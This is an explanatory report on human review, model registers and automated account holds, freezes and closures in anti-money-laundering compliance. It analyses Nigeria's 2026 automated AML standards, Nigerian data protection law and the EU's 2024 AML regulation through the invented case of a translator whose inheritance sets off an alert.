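# Human review and model registers for automated customer decisions in financial crime compliance

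## How an automated flag becomes a restriction on a customer

The law requires banks and payment firms to establish who each customer is, monitor payments, report suspicions to the state and freeze the money of anyone on a sanctions list. Anti-money laundering (AML) refers to the rules and controls against money laundering and, usually, terrorist financing. Sanctions and fraud controls are separate but often run on the same software. Large banks handle too many payments for staff to read them all, so software screens them first, and some of the customers it flags lose access to their money for a few hours or permanently. A customer restriction is any step that limits a customer's access to financial services: refusing, freezing or closing an account, or holding a payment. An adverse decision is any decision that leaves the customer worse off, including a move to stricter checks that doesn't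 stop any payments.

National AML rules mostly follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. The current recommendations date from 2012 (FATF, 2012) and have been amended as recently as June 2026. The February 2025 amendments require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Heavy checks can affect people who haven't been accused of anything. Former politicians and religious institutions told the Netherlands Court of Audit that in some cases they could not open an account, had lost one, or could not send money to relatives abroad. The court published its findings in March 2026.

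### From application to alert

Nadia Rahman, an invented customer, is a self-employed translator who applies for a current account on her phone. The bank starts with customer due diligence, the checks by which it establishes who she is, where her money comes from and how risky the relationship is. Software reads her identity document and compares the details with databases. A match confirms only that the credentials are linked to a registered record, as the Central Bank of Nigeria notes in *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026). Staff usually see only the applications that the software cannot settle, such as one with a blurred passport or one from a company with several layers of owners. If the checks stay incomplete, the bank has little discretion. In 2003, FATF's *The Forty Recommendations* already required firms in that position to refuse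 the account or end the relationship, and to consider reporting the customer.

The software then gives Rahman a risk score based on details such as her occupation, income and country, and updates it as her behaviour changes. The score affects how closely the bank watches her and how often it asks for fresh documents. Typically, a person approves the high scores and never looks at the low ones.

Screening comes next, and most firms repeat it daily. The software compares Rahman's name, and the names on her payments, with sanctions lists and the bank's own watchlists. Names can be spelled in many ways, so the software scores similarity instead of requiring an exact match. A score above a set threshold produces an alert, a notice that a customer or payment may be suspicious. An analyst then compares dates of birth and addresses to decide whether Rahman is the listed person or someone with a similar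 name.

Real matches are rare. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) that 95% of the screening firms in its 2024–25 returns had not found one true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among payments. Analysts at these firms have spent years dismissing alerts and have had no practice in upholding one. Some dismissals are mistakes. The FCA lists poor alert handling among the most common causes of sanctions breaches. It also found customer records with missing or placeholder dates of birth, which analysts cannot use to tell two people apart.

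The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, defines transaction monitoring in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* as the monitoring of behaviour, normally after a payment has gone through. US examiners work from a manual on the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American AML law, and FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* distinguishes two kinds of automated system. Rule-based systems generate an alert under fixed conditions, such as cash deposits of $3,000 totalling $30,000 within 15 days. Adaptive systems compare an account with its own past activity or with a group of similar customers. Many newer ones use machine learning. The model estimates the probability that the activity is suspicious, and the bank chooses how high that probability must be to trigger an alert.

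An analyst can see at once why a rule fired, but a machine-learning alert may rest on dozens of small signals. The Wolfsberg Group therefore suggests using language models to write a summary for the investigator and propose next steps. On the group's *Resources* page, its member banks also describe a growing interest in "agentic" AI, software that carries out a chain of tasks by itself. The summary saves time, but both it and the alert come from software, so the investigator needs access to the underlying payments to check either one.

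Rahman's account has had little activity for a year when 60,000 euros arrives from abroad. The next morning she orders a transfer of 45,000 euros to her brother. Moving money out soon after it arrives is a familiar laundering pattern, so the system raises an alert. The money is an inheritance from her father, but nothing in the bank's data shows this.

### How many flags are right

A hypothetical example shows why customers like Rahman make up most of the review queue. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) launder money. Its system flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 launderers (0.9 × 1,000) and 9,990 innocent customers (0.01 × 999,000), so about 8% of the 10,890 people flagged are launderers.

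The Wolfsberg Group uses two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of actual cases that the model catches, which is 90% in this example. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is only 8% because innocent customers outnumber launderers by 999 to 1. Wrongly flagging even 1% of innocent customers therefore produces far more false alerts than correct ones. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the bank would have to cut the share of innocent customers it flags from 1% to about 0.09%.

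Human review is a second filter. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and clear 90% of the wrong ones (these figures are also invented). They would uphold flags on 810 launderers and 999 innocent people, raising precision from 8% to 45%. If they approved every flag, precision would stay at 8%.

Real banks cannot do this calculation as accurately, because they rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money. Under the Wolfsberg definitions, an alert is correct if it finds suspicious activity, and recall is measured only against known cases. A published precision figure may therefore reflect how often a bank reports its customers more than how often those customers are guilty.

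### From alert to report

Case management software gathers Rahman's alerts, payments and due diligence file into one record, called a case. A first analyst closes the case or passes it up to an investigator, who may search the news, look at linked accounts and ask for documents. The investigator records a conclusion, and an authorized person or committee decides whether to report.

The FFIEC manual notes that legitimate events, such as an inheritance, can make an account look unusual. For that reason, the American 30-day deadline for filing a suspicious activity report starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when software highlights a transaction.

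A suspicious transaction report is a confidential report of suspected crime from a firm to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects and analyses such reports. (In the United States it is called a suspicious activity report, or SAR.) In its note on Recommendation 20, FATF asks for reports on all suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, whatever the amount, though American banks have a general threshold of $5,000. The bank does not have to confirm a crime, since that is the job of the police. Because the requirements for reporting are low, banks file many reports. Dutch banks reported more than 530,000 unusual transactions in 2024, and the eight banks that the Netherlands Court of Audit interviewed had 13,000 full-time posts on the work.

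Decisions not to report can leave less of a record. The examiners' manual still tells banks to document these decisions and the reasons for them, but guidance from October 2025 overrides that instruction. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), US authorities encourage such a record without requiring it, and a short statement is usually enough. This saves work but can leave banks with poorer records of the cases in which a reviewer overruled the software, which are the best evidence of where the software goes wrong.

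Reporting Rahman and restricting her are separate decisions. A bank can report a customer and leave the account open, and the police sometimes ask it to do so in order to watch the money. Under the FFIEC manual, banks should have criteria for closing accounts, but they set those criteria themselves.

### Holds, freezes and closures

| Restriction | What the customer loses | Usual speed | Who usually decides |
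|---|---|---|---|
| Held payment | One transfer, for hours or days | Seconds | Software; an analyst decides on release |
| Refused account | Access to this firm | Minutes to weeks | Software or onboarding staff |
| Frozen account | The whole balance, often with no end date | At once for a sanctions match, otherwise hours or days | Software or an analyst, then compliance staff |
| Closed account | The whole relationship with the firm | Weeks | Senior compliance staff or a committee |

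A person has time to study the file before an account is closed, but not before a payment is held, because an instant transfer settles in seconds and the bank can rarely recover the money afterwards. The Central Bank of Nigeria therefore defines real-time monitoring as monitoring that can stop an activity in time, for example before funds settle irreversibly, and it allows a temporary hold pending review.

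Sometimes the law requires a firm to hold a suspicious transaction. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, a firm must not carry out a transaction that it knows or suspects to be linked to crime until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If they give no contrary instruction within three working days, the firm may weigh the risks and go ahead. If the firm cannot stop the transaction, or if stopping it would probably frustrate efforts to pursue those who benefit, the firm carries it out and informs the authorities immediately afterwards.

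The FCA found that one retail bank's software raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but transactions still went out before anyone applied the restriction, partly because the manual process broke down when fewer staff were on duty. Fewer than half of the firms in the FCA's review cleared alerts within one working day on average. With delays like these, if a person had to approve every hold, the money would often leave before anyone approved it.

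The law can limit the hold. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) allows a firm to delay a domestic sterling transfer by up to four business days if it suspects that a fraudster has deceived the payer. The firm must have reasonable grounds for this suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. The firm may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to pay, and must pay as soon as it has established that it should. It owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

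### The tipping-off rule

The bank holds Rahman's transfer, and an analyst freezes the account the same day. When Rahman phones to ask why, the person who answers may know the reason but be forbidden to tell her. FATF's *Recommendation 21* requires countries to prohibit financial firms and their staff from disclosing that they are filing a suspicious transaction report or related information. This tipping-off rule is meant to stop a launderer who hears of a report from moving the rest of the money and destroying the records.

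National and regional versions of the ban can go further. The European Union regulation also bans disclosing that a firm is assessing a customer's transactions, so the ban applies before anyone has decided to report. American banks must keep even the non-existence of a report confidential. If banks could reassure every customer they had not reported, a customer who got no reassurance would know that they had been reported.

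The tipping-off rule still allows a bank to ask Rahman where the 60,000 euros came from, and a copy of the will might settle the matter quickly. The Wolfsberg Group says a good monitoring system lets analysts contact the customer, directly or through a call centre. When a British firm delays a payment over suspected fraud, the FCA expects it to tell the payer about the delay, the grounds for suspicion and any information it needs, unless the tipping-off rule forbids this or the firm suspects the payer of taking part. Where the rule does apply, Rahman has to answer the bank's questions without being told what it suspects.

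If the suspicion is wrong, the law protects a bank that reported it in good faith. American law also protects the bank from liability for not telling the customer about the report. The provision quoted in the FFIEC manual covers the report, with no mention of a freeze or a closure, but it still encourages banks to report. Under the manual, however, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its own process and decided not to report, unless the failure to report is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

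### Where a person can come in

Human review before a decision takes effect is the only kind that spares Rahman the harm altogether, and it suits closures and refusals better than holds. It is also the easiest kind to reduce to a formality. Human intervention is meaningful when the reviewer examines the case and has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Reviewers often lack time. At one wholesale bank in the FCA review, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation and missed a link to a sanctioned shipowner. Courts have had to decide whether a decision still counts as automated when a person has formally signed it.

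Review can also come afterwards, at the customer's request. The bank can then act at once and re-examine only the cases that customers dispute. This works only if the customer knows there is a decision to dispute and the second reviewer sees more than the first one's conclusion. The tipping-off rule weakens this kind of review most, because Rahman must argue without knowing the grounds for the decision.

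The remaining place for people is above the system, where they approve the model, set the threshold for alerts, test samples of its output and can switch it off, usually without seeing Rahman's file. In the invented bank described earlier, a person in this role who lowers the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.5% spares 4,995 innocent customers an alert, more than any analyst could clear in a year.

A firm records the models it uses in a model register, which many regulators call a model inventory. The register lists each model's owner, purpose, version, risk tier and validation status. The firm assigns the risk tier according to the harm the model could do, and the tier determines how strictly the firm tests and supervises the model. What counts as harm is open to dispute. The Wolfsberg Group argues that financial crime models belong in a different tier from models that measure a bank's financial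 risks. Its five considerations for judging how much a financial crime model matters include the share of transactions the model covers and whether the bank relies on it alone, but not harm to customers the model wrongly flags.

Independent validation is testing by people who neither built the model nor run it. They may work for the same firm; the Central Bank of Nigeria accepts an internal audit team with the necessary skills. A decision log records the inputs, model version, output, reviewer, reasons, outcome and time for a single decision. In Rahman's case, it would show which model raised the alert, what the analyst looked at before freezing the account, and how long that took.

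## Nigeria's 2026 standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems

The Central Bank of Nigeria issued its Baseline Standards for automated AML systems on 10 March 2026. The standards are binding and include most of the controls described so far. They apply to every bank, mobile money operator, money transfer operator and payment firm the central bank supervises. They also name ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for artificial intelligence, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, assesses risk, audits itself and improves. A certificate concerns these processes, so it doesn't show that any single decision was correct.

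Every firm must run an automated system, whatever its size. How elaborate the system must be depends on the firm's transaction volumes, products, customers, geographic reach and own risk assessment. Small firms get no relief if national risk assessments rate their line of business as high-risk. Where another law overlaps with the Standards, the firm should follow whichever requirement is stricter or fits the risk better.

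The first version, the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Exposure of Draft Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solutions* (2025), would have required every firm's system to have AI or machine-learning capability, with 12 months to comply. The final text makes AI optional and adds clauses on human oversight of models, bias testing, ISO 42001 and the conditions for closing alerts automatically.

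Deposit money banks (the Nigerian term for ordinary commercial banks) have 18 months to comply in full, and other firms have 24. The law firm Templars' *Automated AML Solutions in Nigeria* (2026) puts the deadlines at 10 September 2027 and 10 March 2028. Firms had to file a plan by 10 June 2026, and new licence applicants must already comply or have a credible plan. Firms that fall short risk penalties, which can extend to the individuals responsible.

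In May 2026, industry sources told Financial Vanguard that most commercial banks were on track for the June date but almost all smaller operators were not. The newspaper treated June as the deadline for adopting the new system, but only the plan was due then, so its sources may have been judging firms against a harder requirement than the actual one.

### The guidance note

Within three weeks of the standards' release, software vendors were claiming that their products were "fully compliant". The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Implementation of the Baseline Standards for Automated AML/CFT/CPF Solutions* (2026), a guidance note of 31 March, refused to recognise such claims. The regulator does not certify products but assesses how the system works in each firm, and a firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for the result. Systems can pass using fixed rules, machine learning or both.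 Advanced technology without governance will fail, as will purely manual work that is inconsistent, slow or impossible to audit.

The note groups its requirements under defensibility, governance and effectiveness. Defensibility means clear audit trails, explainable decisions and traceable actions, so that a bank can show afterwards who did what and why. The note is written with examiners in mind and does not require the bank to explain anything to the customer.

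In the attached template for the plan, firms must give current and target values for at least four figures: alert volumes, the false positive rate, the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious transaction report, and the time an investigation takes. None of these counts restrictions or how many the bank later reversed. A bank could raise the share of alerts that lead to a report by reporting more customers, without becoming more accurate. Of these figures, investigation time would matter most to a customer like Nadia Rahman, the translator whose inheritance set off an alert, because a faster investigation could free her money sooner.

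### Human oversight and explanations

The phrase "human oversight" appears only once in the Standards, in clause 5.4(a)(iv) on customer risk assessment. If a firm uses AI models for this assessment, its system must support adaptive learning and recalibration under a documented governance framework that includes human oversight and explainability. Adaptive learning means the model adjusts itself to new data, so the clause most naturally means that people must supervise how the model changes. It does not require anyone to check an individual customer's score.

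When AI contributes to an alert, clause 5.5 requires the system to provide "clear, auditable information on the key factors" behind it to support human review. For every alert, whether it comes from AI or a fixed rule, the analyst must see the customer's identity data, risk score, recent behaviour and earlier alerts in one place. The stated purpose is to help a person decide whether to close the alert, escalate it or report the customer, and does not include deciding whether to restrict the customer.

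In Rahman's case the screen would show a translator's declared income, a nearly idle account and 45,000 euros leaving the day after 60,000 arrived. The analyst would understand at once why the alert fired. But the explanation covers only the data in the system, which has no record of an inheritance, so someone still has to ask her about the money.

Explanations of machine-learning alerts are also limited because vendors usually supply tools that only estimate, after the event, how much each input contributed to a score. *Ten risks in Nigeria's new AML rules* (Onyiah, 2026) calls these useful approximations, not definitive causal accounts. Onyiah, a cyber risk adviser who sits on the board of a Nigerian financial institution, proposes that before launch, institutions show a senior compliance officer a live alert with its explanation and see whether the officer could justify the reasoning to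 an examiner and to a customer who objects. A model that repeatedly fails this test is not ready for use in such decisions. The Standards do not require the test, though it would be an easy way to check whether clause 5.5 works in practice.

### Yearly validation and the problem of bias

The standards require independent validation of every AI or machine-learning model at least once a year and after any significant change. Validation covers accuracy, drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), fairness audits, bias tests, and human review, "where relevant and appropriate" to the firm's risk profile. The quoted phrase could qualify the whole list or only human review. Under the first reading, a firm might be able to skip the bias tests.

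The duty covers only AI and machine-learning models. If a fixed rule flagged Rahman, the bank would have to document and justify the rule's thresholds each year, and internal audit would periodically review the whole system. No clause requires a yearly bias test of the rule, even though a crude rule can be as hard on one group of customers as a model can.

Firms also need a definition of bias before they can test for it. Onyiah points out that the Standards set no fairness metric, test method or limit on the disparity between groups. The monitoring clauses encourage firms to use occupation, income, geography and channel, all of which can stand in for demographic characteristics. A model trained mainly on urban employees may score market traders or people who live on remittances as risky only because their payments differ from those in the training data.

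The choice of metric can determine whether a fairness test reveals a disparity. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 innocent customers, of whom 800,000 draw salaries and 200,000 are informal traders. Its model wrongly flags 0.5% of the salaried customers (4,000 people) and 3% of the traders (6,000). The overall rate is 1%, the same as at a bank that wrongly flags 1% of each group, but an innocent trader is six times as likely to be flagged as an innocent salaried customer. Comparing the two groups' rates would reveal this, but comparing precision, the share of alerts that are correct, might not. If laundering were also six times as common among traders and the model caught the same share of launderers in each group, precision would be identical. Both comparisons are recognisable fairness tests, and the Standards allow the bank to choose the one it passes.

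### When software may clear a customer

The cheapest way to shorten a queue of mostly false alerts is to let software close some of them. Clause 5.5(b)(vii) allows this only in "clearly low-risk" scenarios, which must meet four conditions together:

1. The alert came from a rule or threshold that the firm's AML governance committee has reviewed, approved and documented.
2. The decision to close relies explicitly on both the context of the transaction and current data about the customer.
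3. The customer's risk rating is Low and has not changed within the preceding review period.
4. The customer has no earlier unresolved alerts and no open cases when the software closes the alert.

The wording leaves it unclear whether an alert from a machine-learning model qualifies. Under the main clause, a firm could argue that it does because the model's score crossed an approved threshold. The glossary weakens that argument because it repeats the conditions but mentions only a "rule" in the first, omitting "or threshold".

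Rahman's alert could meet all four conditions if the bank had rated her Low and had no other alerts on her. None of the conditions concerns the size of the payment or the pattern that triggered the alert. A sensible closure rule would still leave her case to an analyst, since nothing in her profile explains the 60,000 euros. Other duties guard against a reckless rule. The firm must periodically test past closures to confirm that they do not mask suspicious activity, and internal audit, separately from the compliance department, must review the arrangements every year.

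The firm must also decide what share of all its alerts may qualify for automatic closure, and tell the Central Bank of Nigeria that share and the types of scenario involved. If automatic closures materially exceed the share in any quarter, the firm must report this to senior management and the regulator. The Standards set no maximum, so one bank may choose 5% and another 50%. *Nigeria’s new anti-money laundering rules are among the world’s best* (2026), a Nairametrics commentary also by Onyiah, describes this framework as more carefully structured than its equivalents in several European jurisdictions. It says the board approves each firm's limit, but the Standards assign that approval to the AML governance committee, which may sit well below the board.

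### When software may restrict a customer

The provisions on restrictions are much looser. Under clause 5.5(a)(ii), a system must be able to raise an early alert, where the risk justifies it, that lets the firm demand extra verification or place a temporary hold on a transaction "pending review". The firm must have written procedures for these interventions, which must be proportionate and "consistent with customer rights and experience". A model committee or similar body must oversee the authorisation of automated actions and review them periodically.

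That committee approves a type of action, such as holding any transfer that moves most of a recent deposit abroad, so it does not have to see Rahman's transfer. No clause expressly requires a person to review each restriction before or after it takes effect.

A customer's lawyer would cite several provisions that do point towards human review. A hold "pending review" implies that somebody will review it, although the Standards don't specify who must do so, how soon or with what power to release the money. For sanctions, clause 5.3 provides for automatic holds and blocked applications where there is a "confirmed" match, and firms must have procedures for reviewing potential matches. This suggests that someone compares the dates of birth first, but the Standards don't define confirmation, and a firm could try to let software confirm matches above a very high score. Firms must also set their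 own maximum time, approved by senior management, for reviewing high-risk alerts and recording a decision on them.

Clause 5.7 requires case management systems to offer maker-checker functionality, in which one user proposes a step and another must approve it before the process can finish. If Rahman's bank had applied this control to freezes, the analyst could not have frozen her account alone. But the clause only requires systems to have this function and does not list the decisions that need two people. It also would not cover a hold that software places before anyone has opened a case.

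The standards therefore make it easier to automate restricting a customer than clearing one. Most alerts do not meet all four conditions, so a person must close them. Software may restrict the same customers without a person's approval, provided the bank has authorised that type of action and has procedures it can defend as proportionate.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the two errors differently. When software wrongly closes an alert, nobody complains and the mistake may never be found, but a customer who cannot pay the rent because her money is on hold will phone the bank. The regulator is also mainly worried about undetected crime, and an hour-long hold does less damage than large-scale money laundering. However, the phone call may not help, because the tipping-off rule may stop staff from telling Rahman why her money is on hold, and the Standards themselves give her no way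 to complain or appeal.

Under the Standards, AML transaction monitoring, unlike fraud control, does not have to meet real-time expectations, so speed is a weak reason for skipping human review. A Nigerian bank that holds a payment within seconds on suspicion of laundering chooses to do so, and could have an analyst review the payment first if the risk allowed it.

Strict limits on automatic clearing can also hurt innocent customers by lengthening the queue. In the previous section's invented bank, analysts faced 10,890 alerts, of which 9,990 were wrong. If software safely closed 40% of the wrong ones (3,996), analysts would have 6,894 left, of which 13% would be correct instead of 8%. They could then spend over 50% more time on each. The fourth condition excludes the customers who most need automatic clearing, because a customer with one unresolved false alert cannot have the next one closed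 automatically.

### What the Data Protection Act adds

A firm's AML system must support compliance with Nigerian data protection law, which includes a right to human intervention that the Standards lack. Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing an account very probably has such effects, though a one-hour hold may not.

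The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer has consented, or if a written law authorises it and establishes suitable safeguards for the customer's rights. Banks would most naturally rely on the last exception. Even if a central bank circular counts as written law, it is unclear whether the Standards provide suitable safeguards, because the only one they attach to an automatic hold is the general duty to be proportionate and respect customer rights.

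Even where an exception applies, section 37(3) requires firms to put safeguards in place, including the customer's right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The subsection is not limited to particular exceptions, so the better reading is that a bank owes these safeguards whichever exception it relies on. Firms have to follow the stricter rule where laws overlap, so the omission of human review from the Standards does not excuse a bank from providing it.

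Rahman could demand that a person review the hold on her transfer, because software imposed it. The freeze on her account was far worse, but an analyst imposed it, so the bank would argue that it was never a solely automated decision. The section does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. It also sets no deadline for the intervention and does not require the reviewer to have the authority and information to change the outcome.

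Rahman also has to know that there is a decision to contest. The Data Protection Act requires a firm to tell customers in advance that it makes automated decisions, how these could affect them, and that they may challenge the decisions. Customers can ask for much the same information later. A firm can meet the duty to disclose with a paragraph in its privacy policy, and neither that duty nor the right to ask expressly entitles Rahman to the reasons for her own hold.

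The Act's exemption for crime prevention does not release banks from section 37. The exemption covers processing by a "competent authority", and a private bank would struggle to qualify as one. It also lifts only certain duties in Part V of the Act, while section 37 is in Part VI.

The Act may be most useful before the system goes live, because it requires firms to assess the impact on people's rights before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. They must also consult the data protection regulator if the risk stays high despite their safeguards. According to the IAPP's *From principles to practice*, the directive that implements the Act makes this assessment mandatory for automated decisions with significant effects. A bank therefore has to write down how its software could affect customers like Rahman, which the Standards do not explicitly require.

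### Records without a model register

The record-keeping duties are among the strongest in the Standards. Clause 5.9 requires a tamper-proof, immutable audit trail of everything the system and its users do, including configuration changes and decisions on alerts. Nobody can alter an entry afterwards, so an analyst who took two minutes to freeze an account cannot later change the record to show an hour. The firm must also record the reasons for each action in a case. The system must link customer data, transactions, alerts, user actions and regulatory reports so that an investigator can follow a case from start to finish.

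This comes close to a full decision log. The clause's main omission is the model version. If a bank logs model updates with its other configuration changes, it could work out from that history which version flagged Rahman. A hold placed before anyone opened a case might leave only a time and a type of action, because the requirement to record reasons falls under case management.

The Standards do not use the words "tiered model registry", and they do not require one under another name. The nearest provision is clause 5.2(b)(ii), under which firms must notify the Central Bank of Nigeria of every AML system they use and what each one does. They notify at first deployment, after any material change and on request. The regulator uses this to maintain its own inventory for the whole sector. The entries are systems, however, and one system may contain a dozen models. Other clauses supply parts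 of what a model register would hold:

| Register field | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Governance framework with defined roles (5.9) | An owner for each model |
| Purpose | Notice of each system's main and supporting roles (5.2) | Detail below the level of the system |
| Version | Log of configuration changes (5.9) | A list of versions now in use |
| Risk tier | None; proportionality depends on the firm's own risk (4) | Any ranking of models by possible harm |
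| Validation status | Yearly independent validation (5.5) | Rule-based systems, and a single list of results |

Most banks will need something like a model register anyway, because they can hardly prove that they validate every AI model once a year without listing them. The lack of risk tiers matters more. The standards require the same yearly validation for a model that suggests the order in which analysts read alerts and a model that holds payments, though only the second can leave a customer without money.

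The central bank promised further guidance as appropriate, but it does not appear to have asked for a model register since then. The template in its March guidance note requires entries on system ownership, model validation and change management, but no inventory of models or tiers. Templars mentions no later guidance in its client alert of 11 August 2026. The central bank's chief risk officer spoke about AI at a Lagos conference in November, and THISDAY's *CBN, Stakeholders Harp on Collaboration to Drive Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported warnings about cybercrime but no new rule on models.

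### Whether ISO 42001 is mandatory

Clause 6(d) requires firms to "Adhere to ISO 42001 and/or any other such standards" when they use or govern AI, "as applicable to these Baseline Standards". Onyiah writes that this makes ISO 42001 mandatory, and the earlier Nairametrics article lists adherence to it among the "binding, examinable obligations".

A bank that uses AI and follows no governance standard would be in breach, because "shall" creates a duty and the enforcement provisions cover the whole document. But the bank does not have to choose ISO 42001, since "and/or" lets it follow ISO 42001, another standard of the same kind, or both. ISO 42001 is still the safe default, because the Standards name no other and do not define which others count as "such standards", and an examiner may ask why a bank chose a different one.

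"As applicable" narrows the duty further. It most likely means that firms need to apply only the parts of the chosen standard that are relevant to their AML systems. A firm that uses no AI has nothing to apply the standard to, and the Central Bank of Nigeria confirmed in its guidance note that nobody has to use AI. But few firms will be exempt for this reason, because the glossary's definition of AI includes analytics that detect anomalies or score risk, which much of the AML software on sale does.

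The clause also calls for adherence to ISO 42001 but doesn't mention certification. A bank could follow ISO 42001 without hiring an outside auditor, and a certified bank would still have to satisfy the rest of the Standards. The regulator gives the clause little prominence. Its template lists fifteen requirements for firms to report on, from sanctions lists to user interfaces, and ISO 42001 is not among them. Templars also omits it from its summary.

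## The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation and human intervention in customer decisions

Nigeria's standards mostly leave each firm to decide when a person must look at a customer's case before restricting it. The European Union has written a list of such decisions into law. The list is in Article 76(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on the prevention* (2024). This is Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which also contains the three-day rule on suspicious transactions described earlier. Article 76(5) allows banks and other firms with AML duties to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI, on three conditions:

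1. The system processes only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which deals with customer due diligence.
2. Certain decisions about customers are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
3. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report.

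Article 76(5) applies from 10 July 2027, so courts have not yet had to interpret it. The compliance consultant Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, describes the regulation as a supplement to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 76(5) reaches further than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If AI raised the alert on Nadia Rahman, the translator with the inheritance, and an analyst then froze her account, the analyst's involvement would not by itself take the freeze outside Article 76(5). The bank could argue that the freeze resulted from the analyst's judgement and not from the software, but that is convincing only if the analyst did some work on the file.

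### Which data the software may use

Chapter III covers the checks at the start of a customer relationship and the monitoring that follows, so Rahman's identity documents, declared income and payment history all qualify, but data that the bank bought for marketing does not.

It is less clear how the first condition applies to warnings from other banks. The regulation lets firms form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers, but the rules for these partnerships are in Chapter VI, so the condition, read literally, stops a bank from feeding another bank's warning into software that decides about customers. Staff may use the warning if they assess it themselves, and if it contributes to a refusal or closure, the bank must record its source in the file. In the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, the European Parliament and Council add that firms should not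 deny anyone basic financial services on the basis of shared information.

The literal reading also causes problems for machine learning. Banks often train monitoring models on their past suspicious transaction reports, the nearest thing they have to confirmed cases, and those reports arise under Chapter V. A bank could reply that it used the reports only to train the model, which scores customers using only due diligence data. A supervisor would probably accept this, because rejecting it would rule out much of the machine learning that banks use for monitoring.

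How much the condition excludes also depends on the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). Its draft monitoring guidelines, discussed below, include IP addresses and device locations among the details that may prompt a fresh review of a customer. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns on privacy, objects to this because people connect from cafés and workplaces, or hide their location for their own safety. If AMLA keeps these details in the guidelines, banks can argue that location data is due diligence data and that the software may therefore use it.

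Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion. The data must be accurate, up to date and from reliable sources, and the firm must not use it to take decisions that lead to discriminatory outcomes. For data on criminal offences, the firm must also have procedures that distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. These rules don't cover a model that uses a customer's country of birth or remittances as risk factors but doesn't use her ethnic origin. Privacy First quotes an August 2026 opinion in which the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on bills, found it unclear how the ban on discrimination would work in practice and who would monitor it.

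### Which decisions need a person

The second condition applies only to the decisions on the list. The table compares that list with what banks actually do to customers.

| Decision | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or refusing an account | Yes | The firm enters or refuses a business relationship |
| Closing an account | Yes | The firm declines to maintain the relationship |
| Moving a customer to stricter or lighter checks | Yes | The extent of due diligence changes |
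| Refusing a one-off transfer for a walk-in customer | Yes | This is an "occasional transaction", outside any lasting relationship |
| Holding a payment from an existing account | Not named | The payment belongs to an existing relationship |
| Freezing an existing account | Not named | The relationship formally continues |

The list produces odd results in Rahman's case. A person has to intervene if the bank's software responds to the alert by moving her to stricter checks, which might mean a few more questions. But the list doesn't clearly require anyone to intervene if the software holds her 45,000 euros or freezes her whole balance. It also gives a stranger turned away by a money transfer shop more protection than a long-standing customer whose payment is not sent.

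The gap exists partly because a bank may have seconds to stop a payment. Article 71 also requires it to refrain from a transaction it suspects. Neither reason justifies leaving a freeze unreviewed for three weeks. The three-day rule doesn't limit how long a hold can last, because it allows the firm to carry out the transaction afterwards but doesn't require it to.

A customer's lawyer could argue that a freeze with no end date is a refusal to maintain the relationship. An account that can neither receive nor send money is of no use to its owner, and a bank should not be able to avoid human intervention by freezing an account instead of closing it. The bank would reply that the legislators named occasional transactions and could have named transactions within a relationship too. The bank probably has the stronger argument for a hold of a few hours, but the customer has the stronger one for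 an open-ended freeze, though the wording leaves room for a court to disagree.

The other two conditions are not limited to a list of decisions. Even if an automated decision to freeze Rahman's account doesn't require human intervention, it may use only due diligence data. Rahman may also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the exception for reports applies.

The list also includes decisions to accept a customer or relax checks, so these need human intervention just as refusals do. Many banks now accept straightforward applicants without anyone looking at the file. If a bank accepts 200,000 customers a year this way and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, review would take about 33,000 hours, or 20 full-time posts at 1,650 hours a year. A large bank could afford this, but applicants who now get an account in minutes would have to wait for a reviewer. Banks will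 therefore look for a reading that lets them review only a sample of acceptances, though the words "any decision" count against it.

### What counts as meaningful

The regulation doesn't define meaningful human intervention, but it says the purpose is to ensure an accurate and appropriate decision, which requires a reviewer with both information and authority. Reviewers need to see the payments behind a risk score, not just the score, to judge whether the decision is accurate, and they need the power to choose a milder measure than closing the account, rather than only approve the closure.

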